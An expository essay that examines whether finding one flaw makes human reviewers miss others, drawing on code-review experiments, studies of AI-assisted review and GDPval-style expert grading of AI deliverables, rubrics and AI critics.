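| Null value | Corner case | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) | .275 |
| Corner case | Another corner case | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) | .344 |
| Corner case | Null value | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) | .73 |

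The comment about the null value helped reviewers find the other null-value bug. Spadini and colleagues report that it made them 12 times more likely to do so, but this figure compares odds. The share of reviewers who found the bug was about five times as high with the comment as without it. The comment about the corner case had no clear effect on whether reviewers found another corner-case bug, presumably because they already look for such bugs. The researchers concluded that comments remind reviewers of bugs they would otherwise not consider. The tick-list that mentioned a breast mass seems to have helped radiologists in the same way.

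The researchers did not find satisfaction of search in the experiment. Neither comment significantly reduced detection of the other type of bug, and the researchers saw no reason to hide comments from later reviewers. They also found no significant difference in the chances of finding another bug between people who had found one and people who had not.

The experiment was too small, though, to rule out an effect of the size seen in images. Across the two changes, 27 of 43 reviewers who saw a comment (63%) found the bug of the other type, compared with 30 of 42 who saw none (71%). The difference of about nine points is similar to the loss for faint faces in the forest experiment, but its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 28 points to a gain of about 11.

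Spadini and colleagues argue, based on the phi coefficient, that even a much larger group with the same proportions would have shown only a negligible effect. Phi measures how strongly two yes-or-no facts are related, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect one. Their argument holds for the second change, where phi is about 0.05, but in the first change phi is about 0.18, which most researchers would call small rather than negligible.

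The first change is also the better test. Both groups reviewed code containing the same three bugs, and only the comment differed. Reviewers who saw no comment could still find the first bug on their own, and if finding it made them miss others, the two groups would look alike. They were unlikely to find it when it was the null value, since only two of 17 found the similar bug unprompted. With the corner case, eight of 25 found the similar bug, so more reviewers in the comparison group had probably found the first bug too. An experimenter following the Iowa method would remove the first bug from the comparison version.

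Two other features of the experiment may have worked against satisfaction of search. Somebody else had found the first bug, and the experience of finding it oneself is central to most theories of the effect. The researchers also asked everyone to find as many bugs as possible and to ignore style, which gave reviewers little reason to think that one bug was enough or that a second wasn't worth mentioning. Employers who want the same result could give the same instructions.

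### Files at the end of the list

A reviewer who finds a bug at the start of a long change and misses one at the end may have been distracted by the first bug. Or she may have been tired or in a hurry by the end, and would have missed the second bug anyway.

Popular code review tools list changed files alphabetically. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) examined 219,476 pull requests (proposed code changes) in 138 Java projects. Files near the top of the list received more comments than files near the bottom, even after allowing for the number of lines changed and whether the file contained tests.

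They then ran an experiment with 106 participants, most of them software developers, who reviewed five short files. The first and last files each contained one bug. One bug was a corner case in a function that calculates discounts. Its documentation said that customers at membership levels 2 to 4 get 10% off, but the code gave level 2 no discount. The other was a missing "break", an instruction that tells the program to leave a list of options once it has found the right one. Without it, the program went on to the next option and doubled the shipping cost for British customers. They randomly chose which of the two files came first.

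Participants found the corner case in 34 of 56 reviews (61%) when it was in the first file and 18 of 50 (36%) when it was in the last (P = .011). They found the missing break in 26 of 50 reviews (52%) when it was in the first file and 24 of 56 (43%) when it was in the last, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The first file was on the screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1.

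Fregnan and colleagues suggest that detection of the corner case fell more because that bug takes more effort to find. The reviewer has to understand the documentation and compare it with the code, whereas an experienced programmer can recognise a missing break as a familiar pattern. Consistent with this, an earlier study they cite found that programmers with a larger working memory were better at finding bugs spread across several places, but working memory mattered much less for other bugs.

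The published counts show no sign that satisfaction of search explains the order effect, though in principle it could. If reviewers did worse on the last file because they had already found a bug in the first, those who found the first bug should be the ones who missed the last.

| Order of the bugs | Found the last bug, after finding the first | Found the last bug, after missing the first |
|---|---|---|
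| Corner case first, missing break last | 15 of 34 (44%) | 9 of 22 (41%) |
| Missing break first, corner case last | 11 of 26 (42%) | 7 of 24 (29%) |

Reviewers who had found the first bug did at least as well on the last file as those who had not. Reviewers therefore probably miss more bugs at the end of the list mostly because they spend less time on later files, regardless of what they found earlier. Fregnan and colleagues also found no sign that finding one bug was related to finding the other (P = .888).

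This doesn't rule out satisfaction of search, because careful reviewers find more bugs of every kind. Suppose half of the reviewers are careful and have a 70% chance of finding each bug, and the other half have a 30% chance. Even if finding one bug has no effect on finding the other, 58% of reviewers who found the first bug will find the second, compared with 42% of those who missed the first. The observed gaps were 3 and 13 points, smaller than the 16-point gap in this example, so finding one bug may still have interfered with finding the other. Because every version contained both bugs, the experiment lacks the baseline that the Iowa method would provide.

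Rahman, Codabux and Roy (*Does Order Matter?*, 2026) asked whether the neglect of later files has consequences after the review. They examined 330,343 pull requests with at least two files, from 182 projects, and counted a file as having a hidden bug if the next change to it was a bug fix. The share of files with a hidden bug rose from 56.7% in first position to 61.5% in 30th.

The trend is very weak, and the measure is crude. The researchers identified bug fixes mainly by words such as "fix" or "error" in the programmers' notes, and more than half of all files counted as having a hidden bug. A later fix may also concern an old bug unrelated to the change under review. A file's position depends partly on the size of the pull request, because only very large ones have a 30th file. Since the files are in alphabetical order, those at the end may differ in kind from those at the start.

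Rahman and colleagues have stronger evidence that reviewers spread their attention more thinly over larger changes. Each additional file lowered the odds that a given file would receive any comment by about 8.7%, so ten more files would lower them by about 60%. In the experiment by Fregnan's group, reviewers had 64% lower odds of finding the corner-case bug when it came last, and there was no reliable effect for the other bug. Rahman and colleagues misreport this as showing that bugs in the first file are 64% more likely to be found.

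Reviewers may not notice how order affects their own work. About 73% of participants in the 2022 experiment said the position of the corner case had not affected whether they found it. In an earlier survey by Rahman's group, however, 64% of 1,355 developers were concerned or unsure about whether the default order might make them miss bugs. People may find it easier to believe that order affects reviews in general than that it affected the one they have just finished.

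Anyone testing satisfaction of search in a long report should keep the second flaw on the same page in every version. Otherwise, a reviewer who finds a mistake on page 3 and misses one on page 40 may have missed it because of how people read page 40 rather than because they had found the first.

### Starting from an AI-written review

Many teams now let AI software comment on new code before a person reads it. The comments resemble the marks that software puts on a mammogram, except that they explain what is supposedly wrong. One developer at a company that had adopted such a tool worried that colleagues would assume that "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it", according to *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024).

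Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested what happens when reviewers start from an AI-written review. They planted 48 issues in 12 short programs (six in Java and the same six in Python). Some were errors in the program's logic, but most were problems that make code harder to maintain, such as duplicated code or misleading documentation. Twenty-nine developers, all but one of them working professionals, wrote 72 reviews, 24 under each of three conditions:

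- They reviewed the program without any help.
- They started from a review by ChatGPT, using the model GPT-4, and could keep, change or delete its comments and add their own.
- They started from a review that pointed out every planted issue. The researchers had written it and used ChatGPT to rephrase it, but told reviewers that it was automatically generated.

| | No help | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
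|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the final review, average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues reported, median | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Total time, average | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Confidence from 1 to 5, average | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Reviewers who started from ChatGPT's review reported more issues but no more of the planted ones. Two developers who had not taken part rated the severity of the issues from 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2, the additional issues that unaided reviewers found averaged 1.8, and ChatGPT's additional issues averaged 1.6. The extra issues were therefore mostly minor, such as a suggestion to add explanatory comments to code that was already clear. In one program, ChatGPT overlooked a hexadecimal conversion that used base 8 instead of base 16.

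The reviewers who had ChatGPT's help reported a median of 50% of the planted issues, which is surprisingly low. ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the issues on average, and reviewers kept most of its comments. If they had kept all of that 42% and found the other issues at the unaided reviewers' rate of one half, they would have reported about 71%. They seem to have found only about one in seven of the issues that ChatGPT missed.

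This calculation is rough because it combines an average with a median, and the issues that ChatGPT missed may have been harder for people too. But the result resembles the one for mammograms, where readers found fewer of the cancers that the software had left unmarked. Tufano and colleagues believe the AI review biased the developers, who concentrated on the places it mentioned.

The evidence for where reviewers looked is less direct than it seems. The researchers counted the lines on which reviewers commented, and reviewers of the same program all started from the same AI review. If three people keep the same AI comments, their reviews will together cover fewer different lines than three independent reviews, even if each person read the whole program just as carefully. Individual reviews did cover about as many lines in all three conditions. An eye tracker would have given better evidence.

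According to the line counts, a second reviewer adds less when both start from the same AI review. In one Java program, three unaided reviewers raised eight issues in places that only one of them mentioned, while three reviewers with ChatGPT's help raised three such issues. Teams often ask for two reviews so that one person can catch what another misses, and they lose some of that protection if both reviewers begin with the same list.

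Early stopping doesn't explain the result. Reviewers with an AI review took longer on average, although the difference was not statistically significant. Those who received the complete review kept nearly all of its four or so issues and still added between five and six of their own. They spent 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 for unaided reviewers. Checking the review's findings may have taken time from a fresh search, much as the nodule in the Iowa CT study took time from the other slices.

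A later eye-tracking experiment also suggests that reviewers spend extra time on code they associate with AI. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), developers reviewed four Python files, two of which contained passages labelled as written by an AI model, although people had written all the code. Reviewers spent more time on the labelled passages but did not examine them more thoroughly. If a reviewer has a fixed amount of time, this leaves less for the unlabelled code.

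The experiment by Tufano's group has only 24 reviews in each condition, which the researchers warn may be too few to detect real differences. They estimate that ChatGPT's review had almost no effect on the chance of finding a planted issue, but the margin of error is wide. If an unaided reviewer finds half of the issues, the estimate is consistent with a reviewer finding anywhere from about a third to two-thirds with ChatGPT's help. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and a current model would probably catch more of the planted issues and so raise the total. Even so, *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a paper on how well AI reviewers find bugs, relies on this experiment when it warns against trusting AI-written reviews too much.

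A better model would not necessarily make reviewers more careful about the bugs it misses. A reviewer who has learned that the software is nearly always right can reasonably search less, as long as the remaining bugs are rare or harmless. The complete reviews can't show what such a reviewer would miss, because they left no planted issue for her to find. Researchers could test this by leaving one serious bug out of an otherwise complete review and measuring how often people notice it.

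Spadini's group saw no reason to hide comments from reviewers, whereas Tufano's group recommends opening the AI review only after reading the code. The two recommendations are compatible. A single comment can alert a reviewer to a type of bug she would not have considered, and it doesn't suggest that anyone has checked the rest of the program. A list of nine comments does suggest this, so she may see no need to search the program herself.

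Reading the code before the AI's comments has the same advantage as running the software after a radiologist has finished her report. But it won't save time, since the reviewer must check the AI's comments after a full manual review. A team that uses AI reviews mainly to save time will be tempted to reverse the order.

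## Expert graders of AI deliverables

People who grade AI deliverables often only have to say which of two pieces of work is better, and they can get that right without finding every flaw, whereas programmers who review a colleague's code are supposed to list its bugs. The best-documented example of such grading is GDPval, a test of AI models on professional work. OpenAI collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations and had human experts grade the models' work on 220 of them (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025).

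### How GDPval's graders worked

The graders were professionals from the occupation each task came from. In a later version of the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues add that graders needed at least four years of full-time experience, and that OpenAI accepted about one in ten applicants and paid graders at least $40 an hour.

In OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), each grader received a request, any reference files, and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, some by AI models and some by human experts. Graders ranked the work by how well it fulfilled the request, and could judge an AI deliverable better than, as good as or worse than the human's. They had to explain their choice in writing, but did not have to list every flaw.

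The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. A grader who guesses that a machine wrote a report may look harder for the mistakes she associates with machines.

Graders took an average of 109 minutes the first time they worked on a task, while professionals took an average of 404 minutes to do the same tasks. OpenAI's staff monitored how long the work took and occasionally offered bonuses for completing more of it, subject to quality checks. The bonuses encourage graders to decide quickly, though the checks discourage carelessness.

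Three graders assessed each AI deliverable. To measure agreement, the researchers scored a preference for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a preference for the human as 0, then subtracted the difference between two graders' scores from 1. Agreement averaged 70.8%, compared with the 50% expected if both graders chose by tossing a coin. Graders agreed more about weaker models, but chance explains part of this. For example, graders preferred GPT-4o's work in only 12.5% of comparisons. Ignoring ties, two people choosing at random, each with an 87.5% chance of picking the human's work, would agree in 78% of cases.

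Two graders may disagree because they found different flaws or because they weighed the same flaws differently, and their verdicts alone don't show which.

The main successors replaced the human graders with AI judges. Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks AI models, runs a version called GDPval-AA on the same 220 tasks. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, a single AI model judged the first version, and the June 2026 revision set the scale so that human experts' work scores about 1,000. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a panel of models as the current judges and lists the test outside the company's main index. Experiments on people are little evidence of whether AI judges stop searching too early, but some ideas in the judges' instructions would also suit people.

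### A verdict is not an inventory

Patwardhan and colleagues used a model to sort the graders' written reasons into categories. The table combines their more detailed categories into three.

| Graders' complaint, as a share of all deliverables | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual errors | 2.7% | 3.4% | 2.2% | 3.2% |
| Missing content or wrong format | 8.5% | 23.4% | 10.0% | 22.6% |
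| Broken formatting or unusable files | 3.5% | 6.0% | 5.9% | 9.0% |

The researchers conclude that factual errors are relatively rare, but the table counts the reasons people gave for a preference, not the errors in the work. A grader who preferred the human's slides because the model's were unreadable did not need to mention a wrong figure on slide 12, or to look for one. GPT-5's work failed to beat the human's in 61% of comparisons, but the table gives a reason for only about 18% of its deliverables.

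In the first version of the paper, each deliverable received at most one label, and none if the grader's reason was unclear. If the later table follows the same rule, a report with broken formatting and a false claim counts under only one of the two, so the 2.2% for GPT-5 probably understates how often its work contained a factual error.

The two versions also differ on what went wrong. In the first, GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting and had the fewest problems with following instructions. In the later table, more of the complaints about GPT-5 concern missing content and wrong formats than formatting, and Claude has the fewest. The researchers apparently sorted the reasons differently the second time, which would have been harder to do with a list of confirmed errors.

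They also asked other experts how bad GPT-5's losing deliverables were. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and in another 23% the expert disagreed with the original verdict and preferred the model's work. These ratings measure the overall severity of the problems, but again not their number.

### Does finding one flaw end the search?

Nobody appears to have tested graders for satisfaction of search directly, by giving them the same AI deliverable with and without an obvious flaw and comparing how often they reported a second one. Any claim that it affected GDPval's graders is an inference from radiology, laboratory searches and similar work.

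The nearest evidence comes from translation. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, had professional translators mark every error in machine translations of news articles. Translators then checked a finished list of errors without knowing whether it was their own, a colleague's or made by AI. They could delete, change or add entries.

| Source of the list | Deleted, Chinese to English | Added, Chinese to English | Deleted, English to German | Added, English to German |
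|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same translator | 11% | 30% | 10% | 41% |
| Another translator | 25% | 59% | 21% | 55% |
| An AI system | 29% | 174% | 25% | 202% |

The percentages are shares of the errors on the original list. For every 100 errors that a Chinese-to-English translator had marked, she later deleted 11 and added 30, so about a quarter of her final 119 errors were missing from her first list. For English to German, the share was nearly a third. These were experienced people whose whole job was to find errors, so graders who only have to justify a preference probably leave out more errors.

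The second reading doesn't show that finding the first errors caused translators to miss the others, because a fresh look would also help a translator who had been tired. Some of the added errors may be matters of taste, though the checked lists agreed slightly better with those of other translators. To isolate satisfaction of search, Riley's team would have needed copies of the translations with an obvious error corrected.

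Different people also list very different errors in the same document. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two annotators marked errors in the same summaries. One marked 176 and the other 154, and the overlap was at most 0.34, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means identical lists. One person's list is therefore a poor record of a document's errors, whatever the reason for the differences.

A grader who only needs a verdict can still sensibly stop early. If one of two submissions lacks the spreadsheet the client asked for, no other flaw in it is likely to change the ranking. About 8% of Gemini's deliverables and 6% of Grok's drew complaints of this kind. But stopping early can be harmful in three situations.

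A grader sees formatting errors as soon as she opens a file. Before the researchers improved its instructions, GPT-5 left black squares in more than half of its PDFs and serious formatting errors in 86% of its PowerPoint files. If the grader decides without checking further, she may prefer a tidy report with the wrong conclusion to a badly formatted one that is correct.

A grader who finds an error in one of two reports may not search both equally. If she finds a wrong total in one and then skims the other, the other may win despite a worse mistake. If she instead stops reading the faulty report and reads the other to the end, the faulty report benefits because its remaining flaws go unnoticed. The bias could favor either report, and using many graders wouldn't necessarily cancel it out. *WorkFactory* (2026), which uses GDPval-style comparisons, instructs its AI judge to inspect each submission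 separately before comparing them and to point to specific evidence in both. Human graders could follow the same rule.

Patwardhan and colleagues used graders' complaints to improve GPT-5's work. Many of its failures were obvious formatting errors, so they told the model to check its layouts by converting pages to images. The black squares disappeared, serious PowerPoint errors fell to 64%, and the share of comparisons that GPT-5 won rose by five percentage points. But a wrong figure that no grader mentioned would probably survive this kind of revision. If obvious flaws hide others, graders may notice more wrong figures in the neater documents, and the model will seem to make more factual errors than before.

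### An illustration with 100 graders

In the forest experiment on laboratory searches, people found 58% of faint faces that were alone and 48% when an obvious face was also present. Suppose, purely for illustration, that graders behave the same way when a report contains both a subtle, serious error and an obvious formatting flaw.

One hundred graders compare an AI system's report on a company's finances with a plainer one by a human accountant. The AI report uses last year's tax rate throughout. Graders who notice this prefer the accountant's report, and the rest prefer the AI's. Another hundred graders make the same comparison, but a chart in their copy of the AI report runs off the page.

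| | Neat AI report | AI report with a broken chart |
|---|---|---|
| Graders who notice the tax error | 58 | 48 |
| Graders who miss it | 42 | 52 |
| Votes for the accountant, if the chart costs no votes | 58 | 48 |
| Votes for the accountant, if 10 who miss the error object to the chart | 58 | 58 |

If no grader rejects the AI report because of the broken chart, the report wins instead of losing, because fewer graders notice the tax error. A broken chart would normally lose the report some votes, however. If ten of the 52 graders who miss the tax error reject the report because of the chart, the accountant gets 58 votes with or without the broken chart. Anyone who saw only the votes would conclude that the chart made no difference, although ten fewer graders had noticed the serious tax error.

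Counts based on the written reasons could miss the tax error even more often. Suppose half of the 48 graders who notice the error name the chart as their main reason. An analyst who gives each grader one label will then count the tax error 24 times, compared with 58 times for the neat report. Only ten of the 34 missing counts come from graders who overlooked the error, and the other 24 come from graders who saw it but named the chart.

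Using several graders makes a missed error less likely. If three people work independently, the chance that all three miss the tax error is 7% for the neat report and 14% for the one with the broken chart. The real chances are probably higher, because some errors are hard for everyone to spot.

The real drop for graders could be much smaller than ten points, or zero. A direct test would be affordable. Researchers would need about 390 gradings of each of the two versions to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 58% to 48%. At 109 minutes per grading and $40 an hour, that is roughly 1,400 hours and $57,000. GDPval's design required about 13,900 comparisons (nine per task for each of seven models), so the test would have added about 6%.

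### Rubrics

A rubric does for a grader what a checklist does for a radiologist. GDPval's automated grader used a separate rubric for each task, written by one expert and reviewed by another from the same occupation. Given the rubric and two deliverables, it chose the better deliverable. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, somewhat less often than the experts agreed with one another.

Other tests require a separate answer for each point on the rubric, as the most successful checklist in the laboratory did. *MKA* (2026), which tests AI agents on professional tasks, reports that three human raters gave the same pass-or-fail verdict on 99.7% of the criteria. Their agreement was 99.8% on GDPval's measure, compared with 71% for GDPval's graders.

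This comparison overstates the benefit of rubrics. The criteria in *MKA* are objective, such as whether a calculated value is within a tolerance or a required field is present, so experts have little reason to disagree about them. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) offers a more useful comparison. Three AI judges received the rubric for each GDPval task but had to make an overall choice between two pieces of work, and any two of them agreed in 72% to 77% of cases. That is close to the agreement among GDPval's human graders, although the measures differ slightly. The high agreement in *MKA* probably comes more from asking small factual questions than from having a rubric.

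Agreement among graders also doesn't show that they caught every error. If no rubric item covers sources, three graders can agree on every item and still pass a report that cites a nonexistent book.

How much a rubric leaves out depends on who wrote it. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), experts independently wrote rubrics for the same business cases. The rubrics had 10.7 points on average, and two experts' rubrics for the same case typically differed in length by 3.6 points. Unless the longer rubric just divided the same points more finely, it contained three or four that the shorter one lacked. Rubrics of equal length can also cover different things, so the differences in content may be larger.

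For a newer test, OpenAI also had ordinary people write rubrics. About 100 ChatGPT users proposed everyday tasks and wrote criteria for judging the results, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*. One task was to plan meals for a parent newly diagnosed with diabetes. A rubric for this might cover sugar and portion sizes but not check for a food that interacts with the parent's medication.

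A grader who works down a rubric is much like the radiologists who clicked on lung nodules and missed a breast tumour. The rubric becomes her search template, so she may miss a serious flaw outside it even though she has read the page. As with AI comments on code, she could reduce this risk by reading the whole document and noting her doubts before she opens the rubric.

In AA-Briefcase, the test of office work that Artificial Analysis now includes in its main index, an AI judge marks each point of a rubric pass or fail. Separately, judges compare two models' submissions and decide which has the more rigorous analysis and which looks more professional. Bad formatting therefore loses a report points for presentation but doesn't decide how its analysis is judged. The judges who apply the rubric see only the submitted work, not the files it cites, so they will miss a figure miscopied from a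 source unless the rubric gives the correct one.

Artificial Analysis handles unlisted flaws differently in a test of legal work. A submission scores zero if it contains a material hallucination (an important invented claim) anywhere, so nobody has to predict which claim the model will invent. But the rule covers only this kind of flaw, and a grader still has to notice it.

Some scoring rules give graders no reason to look for a second flaw. GDP.pdf, a test of how well AI models work with long documents, has about 13 criteria per task, and a model must meet all of them to pass. A grader could stop at the first failure without changing any model's score, but the developers would then learn about only one problem in each failed answer. If they want the others, they have to ask graders for them explicitly.

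### AI critics

Software can also search for flaws and give the grader a list. In 2024, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to point out bugs in code written by ChatGPT. OpenAI reported that people working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone, but flagged fewer bugs that didn't exist.

Later AI critics still miss many mistakes. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an AI checker for research papers. Human researchers confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes it flagged in 60 papers (83%), but it found 60% of the 90 mistakes the team inserted into papers. A grader who carefully checks such a list will find most of its entries correct, which is reassuring, but the list may omit four out of ten mistakes.

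Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71 and the worst 30, but all the systems together found 93. Combining them helps because they missed partly different errors. Litvak did not measure false alarms, and a combined list probably contains more of them than any single system's list.

All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. A rubric is well suited to catching omissions because it can list what the document should contain. Missing content was also the most common complaint about GPT-5 in GDPval, where graders could compare its work with the original request and another submission. A critic is more useful for mistakes that the rubric's writer didn't foresee.

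It is less clear how people respond to a critic's list. In *Soda-Eval* (2024), annotators rated a chatbot's replies, then saw the problems GPT-4 had found and could revise their ratings. The ratings moved towards the model's, and overall agreement improved. These changes made the ratings more accurate if GPT-4 was right, but if it had missed a problem, several annotators may have agreed on the same incomplete assessment.

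Translators in Riley's experiment depended less on the AI than the developers, who seemed to overlook most of the bugs that ChatGPT had missed. Translators who started from an AI list deleted about a quarter of it and added many errors they had found themselves. They ended with roughly 2.5 to 2.8 times as many errors as the AI, about the same as unaided translators, who found 2.7 times as many. The AI lists may have been so short that nobody took them for complete. Using them saved 12% of the time for Chinese to English and only 2% for English to German.

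Riley's team also added false errors to the lists to test whether translators would accept them. On average, the translators left 13% of these unchanged for Chinese to English and 25% for English to German. A few people were responsible for much of this, including one who kept 79%. A critic's false alarms could therefore end up in the final list if the person checking it tends to accept them.

One way to use an AI critic without being steered by it is for the person and the AI to search separately. For *JuICE* (2026), a collection of cultural and linguistic errors in AI-written text, two native speakers marked the errors in each response, and two AI models did the same. People then checked the combined list, and an error stayed on it only if everyone who checked it agreed. The AI models could therefore add errors that the speakers had missed without influencing their initial search.

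### Labels that end at the first error

Some datasets are incomplete by design. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors* (2023), annotators marked the steps of AI-generated solutions in order as correct or incorrect, stopping after the first incorrect one. This rule came from Lightman and colleagues, who had used it earlier that year.

Marking only the first mistake makes sense for a chain of reasoning. If step 4 of a calculation is wrong, step 5 may follow correctly from a false number, and annotators would otherwise have to decide whether to call step 5 an error. The rule also saves time and gives a developer enough information to restart the solution from the point where it went wrong.

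Labels that mark only the first mistake in a solution can't show how many it contains. Suppose each of ten steps has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. Solutions will contain one mistake on average, but annotators will mark an average of only 0.65, because about 35% of solutions have no mistake and the others get one label each. More than a third of the mistakes will be unlabelled, mostly in the later steps. Anyone who trains software on this data should treat the steps after the first mistake as unknown rather than correct.

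Applying the same rule to a professional report would lose more useful information. A wrong total on page 3 and a misquoted source on page 14 are unrelated, so correcting the first doesn't fix or explain the second. Graders who stop at the first error would also report more errors from the opening pages than from later ones, and a developer could wrongly conclude that the model makes most of its mistakes there.

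### How grading differs from reading scans

Several differences between grading and radiology could affect how often people miss a second flaw. The direction of each effect in the table is an inference, mostly from the experiments in earlier sections.

| Difference | Likely effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deliverables can be long and have several files | More misses | Time spent on one flaw leaves less for other pages |
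| Many errors are visible only by comparing passages | More misses | The first flaw may take up memory needed for the comparison |
| Graders have an hour or two rather than seconds | Fewer misses | They can go back to a page after they have finished thinking about the first flaw |
| Flaws are common | Fewer misses, but more flaws left out of the report | Graders expect more flaws, but may not think small ones worth mentioning |
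| Graders often only have to choose between two pieces | More misses | One flaw may be enough to decide |

In GDPval, 109 minutes of grading had to cover at least two pieces of work and any reference files, for tasks that took a professional nearly seven hours. Graders could read most reports in that time, but probably couldn't redo all the calculations.

Of these differences, the frequency of flaws is the most likely to change. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), a test of AI systems on freelance projects, graders could often finish quickly because the AI's work had glaring errors. The researchers expect grading to take longer as the work improves. They also trained graders to recognise common AI failures, which helps with familiar flaws but might make unfamiliar ones easier to overlook. The graders agreed in 94.4% of cases, but they could have agreed and still missed the same flaws.

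A grader who usually finds five mistakes in a report has good reason to keep looking after the first. She has less reason if better models reduce the usual number to one. Searchers in the forest experiments similarly missed more faint faces when scenes with two faces were rare. Companies that rely on graders could occasionally include reports with several known errors, to encourage graders to keep searching and to measure how many errors they miss.
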